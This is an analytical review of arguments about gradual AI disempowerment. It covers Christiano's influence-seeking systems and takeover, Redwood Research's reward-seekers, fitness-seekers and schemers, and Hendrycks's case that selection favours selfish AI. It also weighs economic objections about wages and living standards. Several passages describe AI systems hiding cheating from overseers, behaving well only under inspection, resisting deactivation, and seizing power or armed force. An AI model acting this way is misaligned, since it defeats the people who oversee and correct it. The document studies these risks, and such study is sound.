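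In *What failure looks like*, Christiano said he did not know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. Many different goals could lead to influence-seeking, while few match what the developers intended, which makes influence-seeking more likely. But training changes policies gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing by the time it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He considered it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to avoid it.

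A commenter objected to Christiano's argument by citing a well-known AI system that played a boat-racing game. The system kept collecting power-ups and never finished the race, although finishing would have reassured the people who could switch it off. Its policy probably contained no information about those people. Christiano's argument applies only to systems that can represent the connection between their scores and their future influence, so the behavior of simpler systems is weak evidence against it.

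In the early years of Part II, influence-seeking systems are useful. They earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice, because this is how they gain influence. Now and then one fails badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People may fix these small failures so well that they never see a medium-sized one that would have warned them. Eventually society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. At that point, the systems may gain more from the aftermath of a collapse than from continued cooperation. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could set off the collapse. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which leaders discover that the armed forces ignore their orders and that the leaders' attempts to respond depend on the same automated systems.

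Another commenter doubted that the systems would abandon cooperation, because those with the most influence would have the most to lose. The commenter compared this to every national leader launching a coup on the same day, which the world could not easily recover from but which is not therefore likely. A reply cited China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power without especially strong coordination. The first commenter thought the answer depended on how powerful each system was. A group of systems each about as powerful as a company would struggle to cause a catastrophe if the rest opposed them, but a group each as powerful as a country could do so fairly easily.

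In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano put more weight on what AI systems would be motivated to do than on what they would be able to do. He imagined them running warehouses, writing most code, doing most of the work of monitoring other AI systems, and fighting any war that broke out. They could disempower humanity if they all acted to do so, which he said would also be true in his optimistic futures. He did not think it was bad in itself to depend on systems that nobody understands, and remarked that he has no idea how an Amazon warehouse works. On this view, people can control AI systems that would defeat them in a fight, as most governments control their armies, provided the systems follow orders.

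### What Christiano meant by "influence"

The word "influence" caused confusion almost immediately. An article about Christiano's post on the news site Vox took influence-seeking to mean influencing people, as when a start-up founder wins over investors or a campaigner wins over members of Congress. It concluded that training would produce programs extremely good at persuasion. Vox wrote that after a collapse, these machines would still be giving advice that some people would follow.

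Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, commented that this misunderstood the word. Systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, so training selects for them if developers produce them and fail to weed them out. Such systems come into conflict with people when that brings them more power, and he said this could look like robot armies taking control. He also thought Christiano's phrasing systematically misled readers into believing the scenarios contained no such armies.

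Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him and said he should change the word "influence". He counted controlling the military as a central example of influence, but accepted that readers don't think of it first. He had chosen the word over "power" because it was more specific and to avoid a debate about what power is. Influence in his sense is therefore something that AI systems gain, and it includes money and armed force. People lose control when an army stops obeying them.

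He disagreed with part of Shulman's complaint, arguing that a takeover would probably succeed before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, so focusing on the army could make unity look like a solution. He accepted that robot armies were an important part of Part II, but not that they were a short-term concern in Part I. There, he expected developers to manage to build systems that avoid killing people. For instance, the systems could choose actions whose results would look acceptable to people on video, although society could be badly off course even if every video looked acceptable.

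The relevant objections to Part II are that training will not produce influence-seeking systems, that inspectors will be able to recognise them, that they will fail to coordinate, and that states will keep enough people in the chain of command. A reader who mistakes the danger for persuasion will instead ask whether AI systems can change people's minds, whether advertising laws could restrain them, and why people couldn't ignore their advice. That reader would also find rising living standards reassuring, because a prosperous population that takes some bad advice is still prosperous. None of these replies addresses the danger of an automated army that has stopped taking orders.

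In Part II, AI systems acquire influence by being useful, so Christiano would expect better services and higher incomes while they were acquiring it. He would expect the same if the systems were harmless, so prosperity would not help anyone tell harmless systems from influence-seeking ones.

Persuasion may still matter as a method of takeover. Christiano allowed that a takeover could be bloodless, achieved through manipulation and deception, and one commenter could easily imagine an AI taking over mostly by persuasion, using force only at the end or not at all. Evidence that people are hard to persuade would make these scenarios less likely, but it wouldn't affect the likelihood of scenarios that don't depend on persuasion.

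### Whether powerful AI means powerless people

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* reaches a conclusion similar to Part II through a different argument. As Bales presents it, Carlsmith defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent achieve many kinds of objective, such as money, computers and energy. If some AI systems choose actions to promote a goal, then for a wide range of goals they will have a reason to acquire power, and usually to acquire more of it. They may succeed if they are numerous, more capable than people in many domains, and already embedded in the economy and the military. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that their goals include respect for people. Carlsmith explains power-seeking by its usefulness for other goals, whereas Christiano's argument applies even if the system has no further goal, as long as training favours the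 behaviour.

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and asks whether people would then have less. The answer depends on the kind of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not do, and if it is illegitimate, one side's gain is the other's loss. Power to do things can increase for both sides. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and the patients can do more too. Carlsmith's definition concerns this second kind, so AI systems having more power doesn't imply that people have less. A proponent has to show that AI systems would use their power to dominate people or would acquire it by taking what people need.

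AI systems might dominate people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales observes that this would require a system's power to fall within a fairly narrow range. If it is too weak, it cannot dominate anyone, and if it is strong enough, it has little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. There may never be a system between these extremes. Even if there is, it could do better by trading with people than by using force, since employing them would get it their labour without the risk of retaliation, including from AI systems on the human side.

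Whether AI systems would take what people need depends on the scope of the systems' goals, not on that balance. A system that aims only to give sound advice on one share purchase within the next minute needs very little, whereas one that aims to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, could always use more land, energy and materials. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are radically more capable than people and pursue power without limit for the sake of such broad goals. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. He guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, but leaves the question open.

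This is a serious challenge to Part II, because a system that seeks a modest amount of influence might share the world with people. It has almost no bearing on Part I. Bales mentions in his footnotes that many systems with narrow goals could together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without any of them aiming to, but he sets this possibility aside because it would need its own paper. A police system that minimises complaints and a trading system that maximises this quarter's profit both have narrow goals of this kind. In Part I, millions of systems like these send society off course.

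### If money is power

Carlsmith's definition counts money as power, so under that definition rising wealth is some evidence against disempowerment. A family whose real income has doubled can move to a better area, pay for a degree or leave a bad job, so it has not lost every kind of power. Higher incomes count against what Bales calls incapacitation, the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life.

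The evidence for the other losses is much weaker. A family's income can double while its share of total income falls sharply. The smaller share hardly affects whether the family can buy a sofa, but it makes outspending a company in an election much harder. Humanity could therefore lose its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, which is called disenfranchisement, even as nearly everyone grows richer.

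Income is even weaker evidence about control. Money gives people power only while banks, courts and police honour it, and in Part II people hand these institutions, among others, over to AI systems. If the systems stopped obeying, the family's savings would buy only what the systems allowed, and the previous year's income figures would have given no warning. Those figures also leave out things that money does not normally buy, such as command of the army.

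### Fitness-seekers

Researchers have since worked out Part II in more detail. In January 2026, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extended the older idea of a reward-seeker, an AI system that tries to get a high score from whatever is grading it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier set out the principle behind the extension, which is that an AI system's motivations tend to be those that lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. Seeking reward is one motivation of this kind, and Redwood Research calls the wider family fitness-seekers. It describes three main types:

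- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share one reward.
- A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about how training will reinforce the action it is taking now. Basic methods reinforce an action at time *t* in proportion to its return, *G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …, where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ* is a factor that discounts later rewards.
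- A deployment influence-seeker wants to be the system that does the work after release, even if this means giving up reward.

A return-on-the-action seeker might be less likely to attempt a takeover than a reward-on-the-episode seeker, because a takeover would almost certainly need many actions, and a system that chooses each action for that action's own return might not coordinate them. When training gives a single reward at the end of an episode, every action has the same return, and the two types behave identically. Of the three types, the deployment influence-seeker is closest to Christiano's influence-seekers. Redwood Research distinguishes all three from schemers, which perform well in training only as a means to some long-term goal. A schemer has to keep track of why it is performing well. This extra reasoning never improves its score, so training may gradually remove it, leaving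 a system that simply seeks selection.

Developers could catch a reward-seeker with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They truthfully offer the system control of its own training in an isolated environment and see whether it awards itself the maximum score. A pure reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept, even knowing that the developers would then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker would decline and stay hidden. If developers respond to a failed test by training the system until it passes, they may replace a visible reward-seeker with an influence-seeker or a schemer. Christiano likewise said in his talk that a system penalised for cheating may learn either not to cheat or to hide it, and that he could not say which is more likely.

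This gives Part II a structural cause that was less prominent in 2019. A developer with a visibly misaligned system can deploy it anyway, train away the warning signs, or stop and lose the race to its competitors. Redwood Research thinks that if there were no race, it would not be exceptionally difficult for developers to avoid training away the warning signs. It says they may notice the misalignment several times and still go ahead, because the systems' work is so valuable.

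Fitness-seekers might also leave people in charge. Redwood Research's May follow-up, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, noted that many of them would take little to satisfy. If a system wants only a high score, its developers can give it one in return for good behaviour. Different copies would also have little reason to help one another, since each wants reward for itself. This resembles Bales's point about narrow goals, and it makes these systems much less frightening than the ones Christiano described.

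Redwood Research nevertheless describes four ways in which fitness-seekers could contribute to disempowerment. The first closely resembles Part I. A fitness-seeker does good work only where somebody might check it, so its research on AI safety could look impressive but have no substance. Research on making AI more capable is easier to check and would suffer less. The second is instability, in which one copy picks up an ambitious goal partway through its work and spreads it to others through shared memory or messages. Redwood Research cites the period when xAI's Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" as a case of an odd trait spreading in this way. Third, an adversary could get a fitness-seeker's help by promising it a modest reward. Fourth, a sufficiently capable system might take power to secure the small thing it wants, because people could change their minds about providing it. Bales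 allows for something similar where seizing control would be easy. This possibility makes narrow goals less reassuring, but only in systems so capable that they could take over with very little effort or risk.

The evidence so far concerns reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found it in frontier models and reported that it trended upwards over one production training run. OpenAI writes that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader wants, without special prompting. Its definition of reward-seeking covers both a system that values approval for its own sake and one that pursues approval to gain influence later. The first might seek nothing beyond a high score, while the second is the kind Christiano warned about. A measurement that counts them together cannot show how far the scenario in Part II has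 begun.

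## Natural selection among AIs

Christiano's influence-seeking systems emerge when training selects among possible versions of a single model. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applies a similar idea to the whole population of AI systems, in which companies copy some designs and abandon others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that natural selection will shape this population and favour selfish systems, and that humanity could lose control of its future as a result.

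### Three conditions

Natural selection does not require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for it, and Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all of them:

- **Variation:** individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so developers will produce many kinds of system.
- **Retention:** each generation resembles the one before. Developers adapt older models, and even when they train a new one from scratch they reuse designs, data and training environments.
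- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others. A system's fitness is how much it propagates, whether through copies, imitations or successors.

Web browsers are an example of natural selection outside biology. Chrome gained users by adding features they liked, while Internet Explorer lost users because it was slow and displayed pages badly. Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

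The conditions for natural selection are easy to meet. Hendrycks lists musical genres and car designs among the things that evolve, and nobody expects either to threaten humanity. He thinks AI systems are more dangerous because they can act for themselves, could eventually exist without people, and compete with people directly. He says the important question is how strong the selection will be, which depends on how many different systems there are, how fast they adapt and how hard their owners compete. In a scenario he considers highly improbable, one trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and dominates the market, so its researchers' intentions determine what AI is like. Selection would be weak because the laboratory would have no serious rivals.

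### Why selection might favour selfishness

Suppose one AI agent has the rule "never break the law" and another has the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when this is hard to detect. It may rarely do so, but when it's profitable, its owner gains an advantage. That owner's business grows, and competitors adopt similar agents. Hendrycks expects selection to favour self-preservation in much the same way. A system so entangled in a company's daily work that removing it would be a nuisance will probably last longer than one that is easy to remove, even if neither wants to survive.

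Evolution has also produced a great deal of cooperation. Vampire bats, for example, give blood to group members that have failed to feed. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind such behaviour would not protect people. Animals return favours when both sides have something to offer, and people may eventually have little to offer AI systems. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would resemble one another much more than they resemble us. Cooperative groups can defeat other groups, but a group of only AI systems might defeat one that had to wait for its human members. In his lecture slides of the same name, Hendrycks adds that as AI systems become more advanced, they will have less reason to trade with people. If so, Bales's suggestion that they could do better by trading than by using force would become less reassuring over time.

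### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks uses "selfish" roughly as evolutionary biologists do, for behaviour that helps an individual's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. This information is genes in an animal, and in an AI system it might be code or the behaviour that other systems copy from it. Behaviour can be selfish in this sense without any selfish intention, as when a lion kills another male's cubs and so helps his own genes to spread, though he knows nothing about genes. Hendrycks says that selfishness and altruism in his paper concern the propagation of information, "not wellbeing".

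*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. The definition covers systems that deceive people or prevent their own deactivation. It also covers a chatbot so charming that people would object to its removal, a system that helps developers build AI that is harder to understand, and a system that automates a task and leaves people without jobs, even if that system has no concept of what a human is.

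Suppose a company buys a payroll program that replaces eight clerks. The program is accurate, follows instructions and stops when told to. It is selfish under this definition because it has spread into work that people used to do, though few people would call it that. If programs like this count, it is easy to show that selection favours selfish AI, since companies do buy software that saves them wages. But these purchases are very little evidence of whether selection favours deception or resistance to being switched off, which are the traits that would make AI systems hard to control.

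### From lost work to lost control

The broad definition does capture the important point that supervising machines is itself a job. Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI system has written successful advertisements for a year from detailed human instructions. The managers stop checking its work because they never find anything to correct. They then replace the detailed instructions with a request for a new campaign, and later let the system use bank accounts, direct other AI systems, and hire and fire staff. Each change saves money but also removes someone who might have noticed a problem, so people lose economic relevance and control at the same time.

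Losing their work could also make it harder for people to regain control. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue that even if society provides for the unemployed, people may have little reason to acquire skills once machines do almost everything. They might then be unable to run the economy themselves if they wanted to take it back. If AI systems also take over the design of new AI systems, people lose much of their say over what those systems will be like.

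Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who lose economic relevance lose the bargaining power that made institutions serve them. Hendrycks argues that they also stop supervising the machines and forget how to replace them. Guaranteeing everyone a vote and a comfortable income would partly address the worry about bargaining power, but it would not restore human supervision of the machines.

### What a growth advantage shows

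A small advantage can transform a population if it lasts long enough. Suppose that 1% of AI systems are selfish, and that their numbers grow by 10% per generation while the numbers of all other systems grow by 8%. The ratio of selfish systems to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and is 1.10/1.08, or about 1.0185, times larger after each generation. To reach 99 to 1, it has to become 99 × 99 = 9,801 times larger. The number of generations this takes is

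*n* = ln(9,801) / ln(1.10/1.08) ≈ 501.

| Generation | Selfish share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 6% |
| 250 | 50% |
| 400 | 94% |
| 500 | 99% |

Hendrycks relies on a more general result, the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average value changes from one generation to the next. If copying is perfect, the change in the selfish share *p* is

Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*w*ₛ − *w*ₒ) / *w̄*,

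where *w*ₛ and *w*ₒ are the growth factors of the selfish systems and the others (here 1.10 and 1.08), and *w̄* is the average for the whole population. When the share is 1%, it rises by only about 0.02 percentage points per generation. At 50%, it rises by almost half a point. The early stages would therefore be easy to miss.

How soon this happens depends on how long a generation lasts. At one generation a year, 500 generations would take 500 years. Hendrycks imagines that AI systems could eventually modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At a hundred modifications an hour, 500 generations would take five hours.

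The calculation predicts which systems spread, but not what happens to people. If the selfish systems are payroll programs, the result is many payroll programs and few payroll clerks, and the former clerks might be rich or destitute. If the selfish systems deceive their owners, the same percentages describe something much more alarming. The other systems still grow by 8% per generation, so their share shrinks even though there are far more of them at the end than at the beginning.

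The result also depends on the advantage lasting. If inspectors found and deleted 2% of the selfish systems in each generation, the selfish growth factor would fall from 1.10 to 1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078. The selfish share would then shrink, because the other systems grow by a factor of 1.08. A fairly small amount of reliable policing would therefore reverse the trend, if people could recognise the selfish systems and wanted to remove them.

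### Where the argument turns to welfare

Hendrycks's main conclusion concerns control, but he also expects people's lives to get worse. One reason is what he calls enfeeblement. He worries that very helpful AI could leave us as dependent as the people in the film *WALL-E*, who have become too weak to walk and rely on machines for everything they want. People might also come to prefer artificial companions and lose the ability to maintain human friendships. If living well includes being capable and having real relationships, these changes would reduce welfare, although income surveys would not measure the loss.

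Hendrycks's other, more drastic reason is that some AI systems might be able to edit their own values. Those that cared about beauty or friendship would sometimes sacrifice fitness for them, and would lose out to systems that cared only about spreading. He calls this "fitness convergence", and he expects the winners to displace whatever stood in their way, including people. They could do this without hating people, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside compare the harm to someone removing an ant colony from a lawn.

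This goes well beyond the claim that AI systems will spread faster than people. A species can have high fitness and low welfare, or the reverse. Farm chickens are numerous and most of them live badly, while people in rich countries have few children and live rather well. Hendrycks notes that maximising a species' fitness does not necessarily maximise its happiness. So AI systems could have higher fitness than humans without making humans miserable. His warning that we might become a "second-class species" is about rank, and a pet cat has a low rank but often a comfortable life. His argument that losing control would lead to losing welfare requires that AI systems seek resources people depend on, or damage those resources as a side effect, and that nothing stops them.

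### Cowen's objection

The economist Tyler Cowen responded in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that a claim this serious needed a formal model. One thing he proposed including was that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, as they had already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He allowed that some people might choose ruthless systems but doubted that everyone would, since he does not look for ruthlessness when he hires employees and research assistants.

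Cowen also suggested that people could bind AI systems with principal-agent contracts, which give someone who works on another person's behalf a reason to do it well. He argued that such a contract might get the best possible result from an AI system that does not mind risk. A system that dislikes risk may do less than people would like, but it would probably still do a good deal, since people would stop investing in systems that did nothing.

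Contracts could protect people's incomes, but people might still lose control. In the textbook solution for an agent that does not mind risk, the agent pays a fixed fee and keeps whatever else it earns. Suppose Priya owns a factory, and an AI system pays her 900,000 a year to run it. The system keeps any profit above that, so it has an incentive to run the factory well, and Priya doesn't need to monitor it. She has a good income as long as the courts can make the system pay. But the system makes all the decisions about the factory, and if it runs the factory well, it accumulates money that it can use elsewhere.

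### Comparing AI to domesticated animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will therefore produce selfish systems. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. The most important here is whether selection is blind or guided. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, just as wolves do. But breeders want friendly dogs and do not usually breed from those that attack people, so most dogs are friendly.

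In a summary of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) defines domestication as human control over reproduction. By this standard he considers AI systems domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. He also argues that fierce competition between companies need not produce dangerous products. Aviation and nuclear power became safer because the public demanded safety, he argues, and even hostile states would not want weapons that turned on their makers. He does agree with Hendrycks, however, that the results could be very dangerous if people ever let superintelligent systems compete in an environment where the most ruthless survived and reproduced.

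Hendrycks had anticipated this kind of objection in an appendix. He argued that developers under pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so natural selection operates through their choices. In support, he quoted Godfrey-Smith as saying that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. Boudry and Friederich would later use Godfrey-Smith's framework against Hendrycks. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside give the example of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit that intended to be free of financial pressure but became a "capped-profit" company when it needed money to keep up with its rivals.

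Competition alone does not seem to determine whether harmful traits spread among AI systems. It also matters what buyers can detect and whom the product harms. Dog breeders compete for customers, and the competition rewards friendliness because customers can tell when a dog bites. Volkswagen sold cars whose software reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. This worked because drivers could not see the difference and other people breathed most of the fumes. An AI system that behaves well only under inspection could spread for the same reasons.

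Aviation supports both sides. Hendrycks cites a 95% fall in US commercial aviation deaths over twenty years, which he attributes to regulation and Boudry attributes to consumers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside blame competition with Airbus for Boeing's hurried update of an airliner, which led to two crashes and 346 deaths. Customers and regulators could respond to the danger that competition had produced because everyone could see the crashes, but they could not respond to a deception that nobody had discovered.

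Some of the disagreement is also about timing. Cowen expects people to shape AI in this way "at least for a while", and Boudry's point that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by itself described AI development in early 2025. His comparison weakens as AI systems do more of the work of designing their successors. Hendrycks's most alarming predictions concern a period when AI systems do most of that work, so AI could be domesticated now and become feral later.

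### What pleasing users protects

AI systems could continue to please their users and still replace other people. The payroll program pleased the employer who bought it by replacing eight clerks, who were not its users. It was therefore obedient and, in Hendrycks's broad sense, selfish. Cowen, Boudry and Friederich give good reasons to doubt that selection will favour systems that defy their owners, but these are not reasons to think that anyone will remain economically relevant.

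Users would protect their own welfare fairly well where they can judge what they are getting. A patient will eventually notice that a treatment has not worked, and a customer knows whether a parcel has arrived. Users do worse when something pleases them without benefiting them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside give the example of social media companies, which keep the formats that hold people's attention and drop the rest, even if people would be better off without the formats that are kept.

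Influence over society is harder to protect in this way, because nobody can secure it by switching to a different assistant. Even if each person gets exactly the assistant she wants, these choices together may produce an economy that nobody wanted. Hendrycks makes a similar point using the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods can become highly segregated even though every resident would like some diversity. Developers also have more reason to please large customers than small ones, so a company that runs a million AI agents would have much more say in what developers build than a family that uses one.

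### Companies that serve only one another

Pleasing users might not protect anyone in an economy where machines trade only with each other. *TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, describes a "production web" of automated companies that trade in closed loops and damage human well-being.

An automated mine could sell metal to a factory that sells robots to a power company, which in turn sells electricity to the mine. Each company would serve its customers, but none of those customers would be people. People could not go on strike, because they would not work at these companies, and they could not boycott products they did not buy. If the mine polluted a river, its customers would lose nothing. A mine that paid to keep the river clean would have to charge more for its metal and might go out of business.

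The harm here is a loss of welfare, because people need the river. No machine has to deceive anyone or want power. People could still protect themselves if the state were able and willing to enforce a law against pollution, so the argument depends on the state failing to do so, perhaps because it fears losing the companies to a rival. Measurements of health and water quality would be good evidence of whether people were being harmed, but they might look reassuring while the web was small. By the time they worsened, the companies could be difficult to stop.

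### A civilisation without experience

*Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), considers what might happen to artificial minds that work for wages. If the best earners multiply, happiness will survive only if it makes minds more productive. Consciousness might disappear for the same reason, since minds without any experience would replace conscious ones if they could do the work more cheaply. If they also replaced humans, Earth might have an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit from it, which Bostrom calls a "Disneyland with no children".

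The harm in this case is that nobody is left whose life could go well or badly, even though economic output might be enormous. The argument works only if a mind could do all this work without being conscious, and nobody knows whether that is possible. If such intelligence requires consciousness, selecting for productive workers would preserve consciousness. The argument also requires humans to disappear, since any who remained could still enjoy what the machines produced.

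Hendrycks worries instead that evolution might trap AI systems in endless conflict, in which they could suffer as animals do. He therefore recommends not building systems that can suffer. But if the systems replaced us anyway, this precaution would make Bostrom's empty civilisation more likely, at least if a mind that cannot suffer cannot experience anything else either.

### Erosion of control

Hendrycks returned to the loss of control two years later, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, include a short passage called "Erosion of Control", which needs neither selfish AI nor natural selection. It describes the following process:

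1. Automation displaces workers, perhaps across whole sectors at once.
2. Companies that let AI guide their decisions outpace those that do not, and managers cannot supervise the systems without slowing them down.
3. The economy becomes so fast and complicated that people need still more AI to keep up with it.
4. People lose the skills to run essential services themselves, and stopping the machines would cut off their livelihoods.
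5. Armed forces become equally dependent, because a country that removed AI from its military would be unable to defend itself.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, people give up control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money, without anyone seizing power. As in Hendrycks's earlier work, the loss of economic relevance comes first and contributes to the loss of control. The harm is somewhat different from that in the earlier work, because *Superintelligence Strategy* is about national security and treats the loss of control mainly as a threat to it.

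The recommendations have changed too. In 2023, Hendrycks urged companies and countries to cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures". *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a voluntary pause would fail because rivals would not trust one another to observe it. It recommends threatening to sabotage the most dangerous projects and keeping AI away from terrorists. It also calls for states to become more competitive by adopting AI in their economies and armed forces, with some safeguards. Adopting AI this way might be sensible for any one state, but it adds to the competitive pressure that leads to the loss of control described in the passage on erosion.

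The machines in this passage might still stop if someone ordered them to, but giving the order would become more expensive. If AI systems produce 5% of a country's income, switching them off would at first cost about as much as a severe recession. If they produce 80%, it would cost most of the country's income. The more people's welfare depends on AI, the harder it becomes for them to use whatever control they have left, so a long period of rising living standards could contribute to their loss of control.

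## The objection from rising living standards

Kulveit and colleagues, Christiano and Hendrycks all allow for a period in which people grow richer while the process they fear is under way. Sceptics ask why that period should end, or why anyone should call it disempowerment. Their arguments draw on history, on the fact that people can live well without wages, and on the fact that a small share can still be a large amount. The same writers often make all three arguments, but each would refute a different claim.

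### Machines that replaced muscle

In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson compares artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, to the steam engine. Physical strength used to bring people status, power and income. Engines then outdid human muscle, and many people suffered in the process, but Stevenson writes that "few would argue that humans were not made better off."

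Living standards have risen greatly over the past two centuries. Economic historians estimate that average world income per person, adjusted for prices, is more than ten times what it was in 1820. Life expectancy at birth has risen from about 30 years around 1800 to more than 70 today. The share of people living in extreme poverty has fallen from roughly three-quarters in 1820 to about a tenth now. The early figures are reconstructed from patchy records, but no plausible error in them would reverse these trends.

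People also kept finding work as old jobs disappeared. Ben Thompson points out in his technology newsletter Stratechery (*AI and the Human Condition*, January 2026) that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and only 1% did two centuries later. Food became cheap and plentiful, and the displaced workers' descendants took jobs that nobody in 1810 could have described. In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok calculates that American working hours have fallen by about 40% since 1870, from nearly 3,000 a year to about 1,800, without a matching rise in unemployment. If machines took over another 40% of the work, the remaining work could be divided so that 40% of workers were unemployed or so that everyone worked a three-day week.

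Stevenson presents evidence that higher incomes go with greater welfare, at least on average. Across countries, life satisfaction has a correlation of roughly 0.8 with the logarithm of income per head. Doubling income from 10,000 to 20,000 a year therefore comes with about the same gain in satisfaction as doubling it from 40,000 to 80,000. She finds no income above which the gains stop. However, people's sense that their lives have meaning was higher in poor countries than in rich ones.

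The historical argument is strongest as a claim about what happens over several generations. In Britain between 1760 and 1840, output per head rose while real wages barely moved. In England and Wales, life expectancy broadly stagnated until the 1870s. A typical person born as the new machines were spreading had stopped working before the machines benefited people like her.

If AI follows the same pattern, the claim that machines will leave people poorer by taking over most existing jobs is false. Drago and Laine directly make this claim, which predicts an absolute loss of welfare. In Thompson's version of the objection, people always find new work that others will pay for. If that is right, they also keep their economic relevance, and gradual disempowerment loses its main cause. Rising incomes alone would not show that people stay economically relevant, because incomes could also rise in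 a world where nobody worked.

### Living without wages

Matthew Barnett, a persistent critic of the idea that disempowerment must be bad, does not base his case on wages staying high. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he put the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks, whereas AGI as he defines it could replace them at every task, including new ones.

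He uses a standard model in which output *Y* depends on technology *A*, labour *L* and capital *K*:

*Y* = *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker:

*w* = ∂*Y*/∂*L* = *aAL*ᵃ⁻¹*K*ᵇ

Because *a* is less than 1, adding workers lowers the wage if nothing else changes. An AI system that can do any job counts as a worker. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, output starts at 100, and people earn 60 of it in wages. AI then makes the workforce ten times larger. Output rises to 100 × 10⁰·⁶ ≈ 398, while each worker's wage falls to 10⁻⁰·⁴ ≈ 40% of its old level, so people now earn about 24 in wages. The remaining 374 goes to whoever owns the AI systems and the other capital. If people used to receive the whole 100, they are better off as a group if they get more than 76 of that 374.

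In practice, capital would also grow and technology would improve. If capital grew tenfold too in this example, wages would return to their original level, and better technology could push them higher. Barnett therefore thinks wages might rise for many years. But he expects them to fall eventually, because land and energy are limited and, in his view, technological progress is too. He says he is "not arguing that humans will starve to death", because people could live on dividends, government payments and charity.

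Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, develop this into a forecast that full automation will make most people vastly better off. Their company, Mechanize, published the essay and aims to bring that future about as soon as possible, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They offer three precedents:

- **Child labour.** Families once needed their children's earnings. As machines made adults more productive, families could do without them, and societies came to see childhood as a time for school and play.
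- **Social spending.** In rich countries, the share of national income that goes to pensions, health care and other support has risen from single digits in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35%.
- **Qatar.** Migrants make up about 94% of the workforce, but most government benefits go only to citizens, who can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. After full automation, machines would be in the migrants' position and all of humanity in the citizens'.

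They calculate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Even without these payments, people with some property would do well, because even a small holding would be worth a great deal. They accept that people who own almost nothing might starve, but consider the risk small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", which leaves out most of the world's population.

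Barnett and colleagues expect governments to share the wealth because they think the rich have less political power than people suppose. They argue that if wealthy people could get their way, progressive taxes and large welfare programmes would have disappeared long ago. This argument assumes that ordinary voters keep their influence over the state. Kulveit and colleagues predict that voters will lose it, so anyone who relies on transfers to protect welfare has to first show that this prediction is wrong.

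Thompson is similarly optimistic, but for a different reason. He was answering *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who worry about inequality among people. They argue that saving by the rich has tended to limit itself in the past, because an extra hammer is worth less when there are too few people to use it. If robots can replace those missing workers, they argue, then without a steep worldwide tax on capital, almost everything would end up belonging to those who were richest at the start, saved the most and invested for the long run.

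Thompson replies in Stratechery that if AI can do every job, robots can do every job for everyone. He asks why it should matter who owns them "if every material desire is already met". He also doubts that people would stop working, arguing that the desire for human podcasters, artists and lovers would support an economy of its own. Drago and Laine would reply, as they did about human teachers, that somebody still has to pay for human work.

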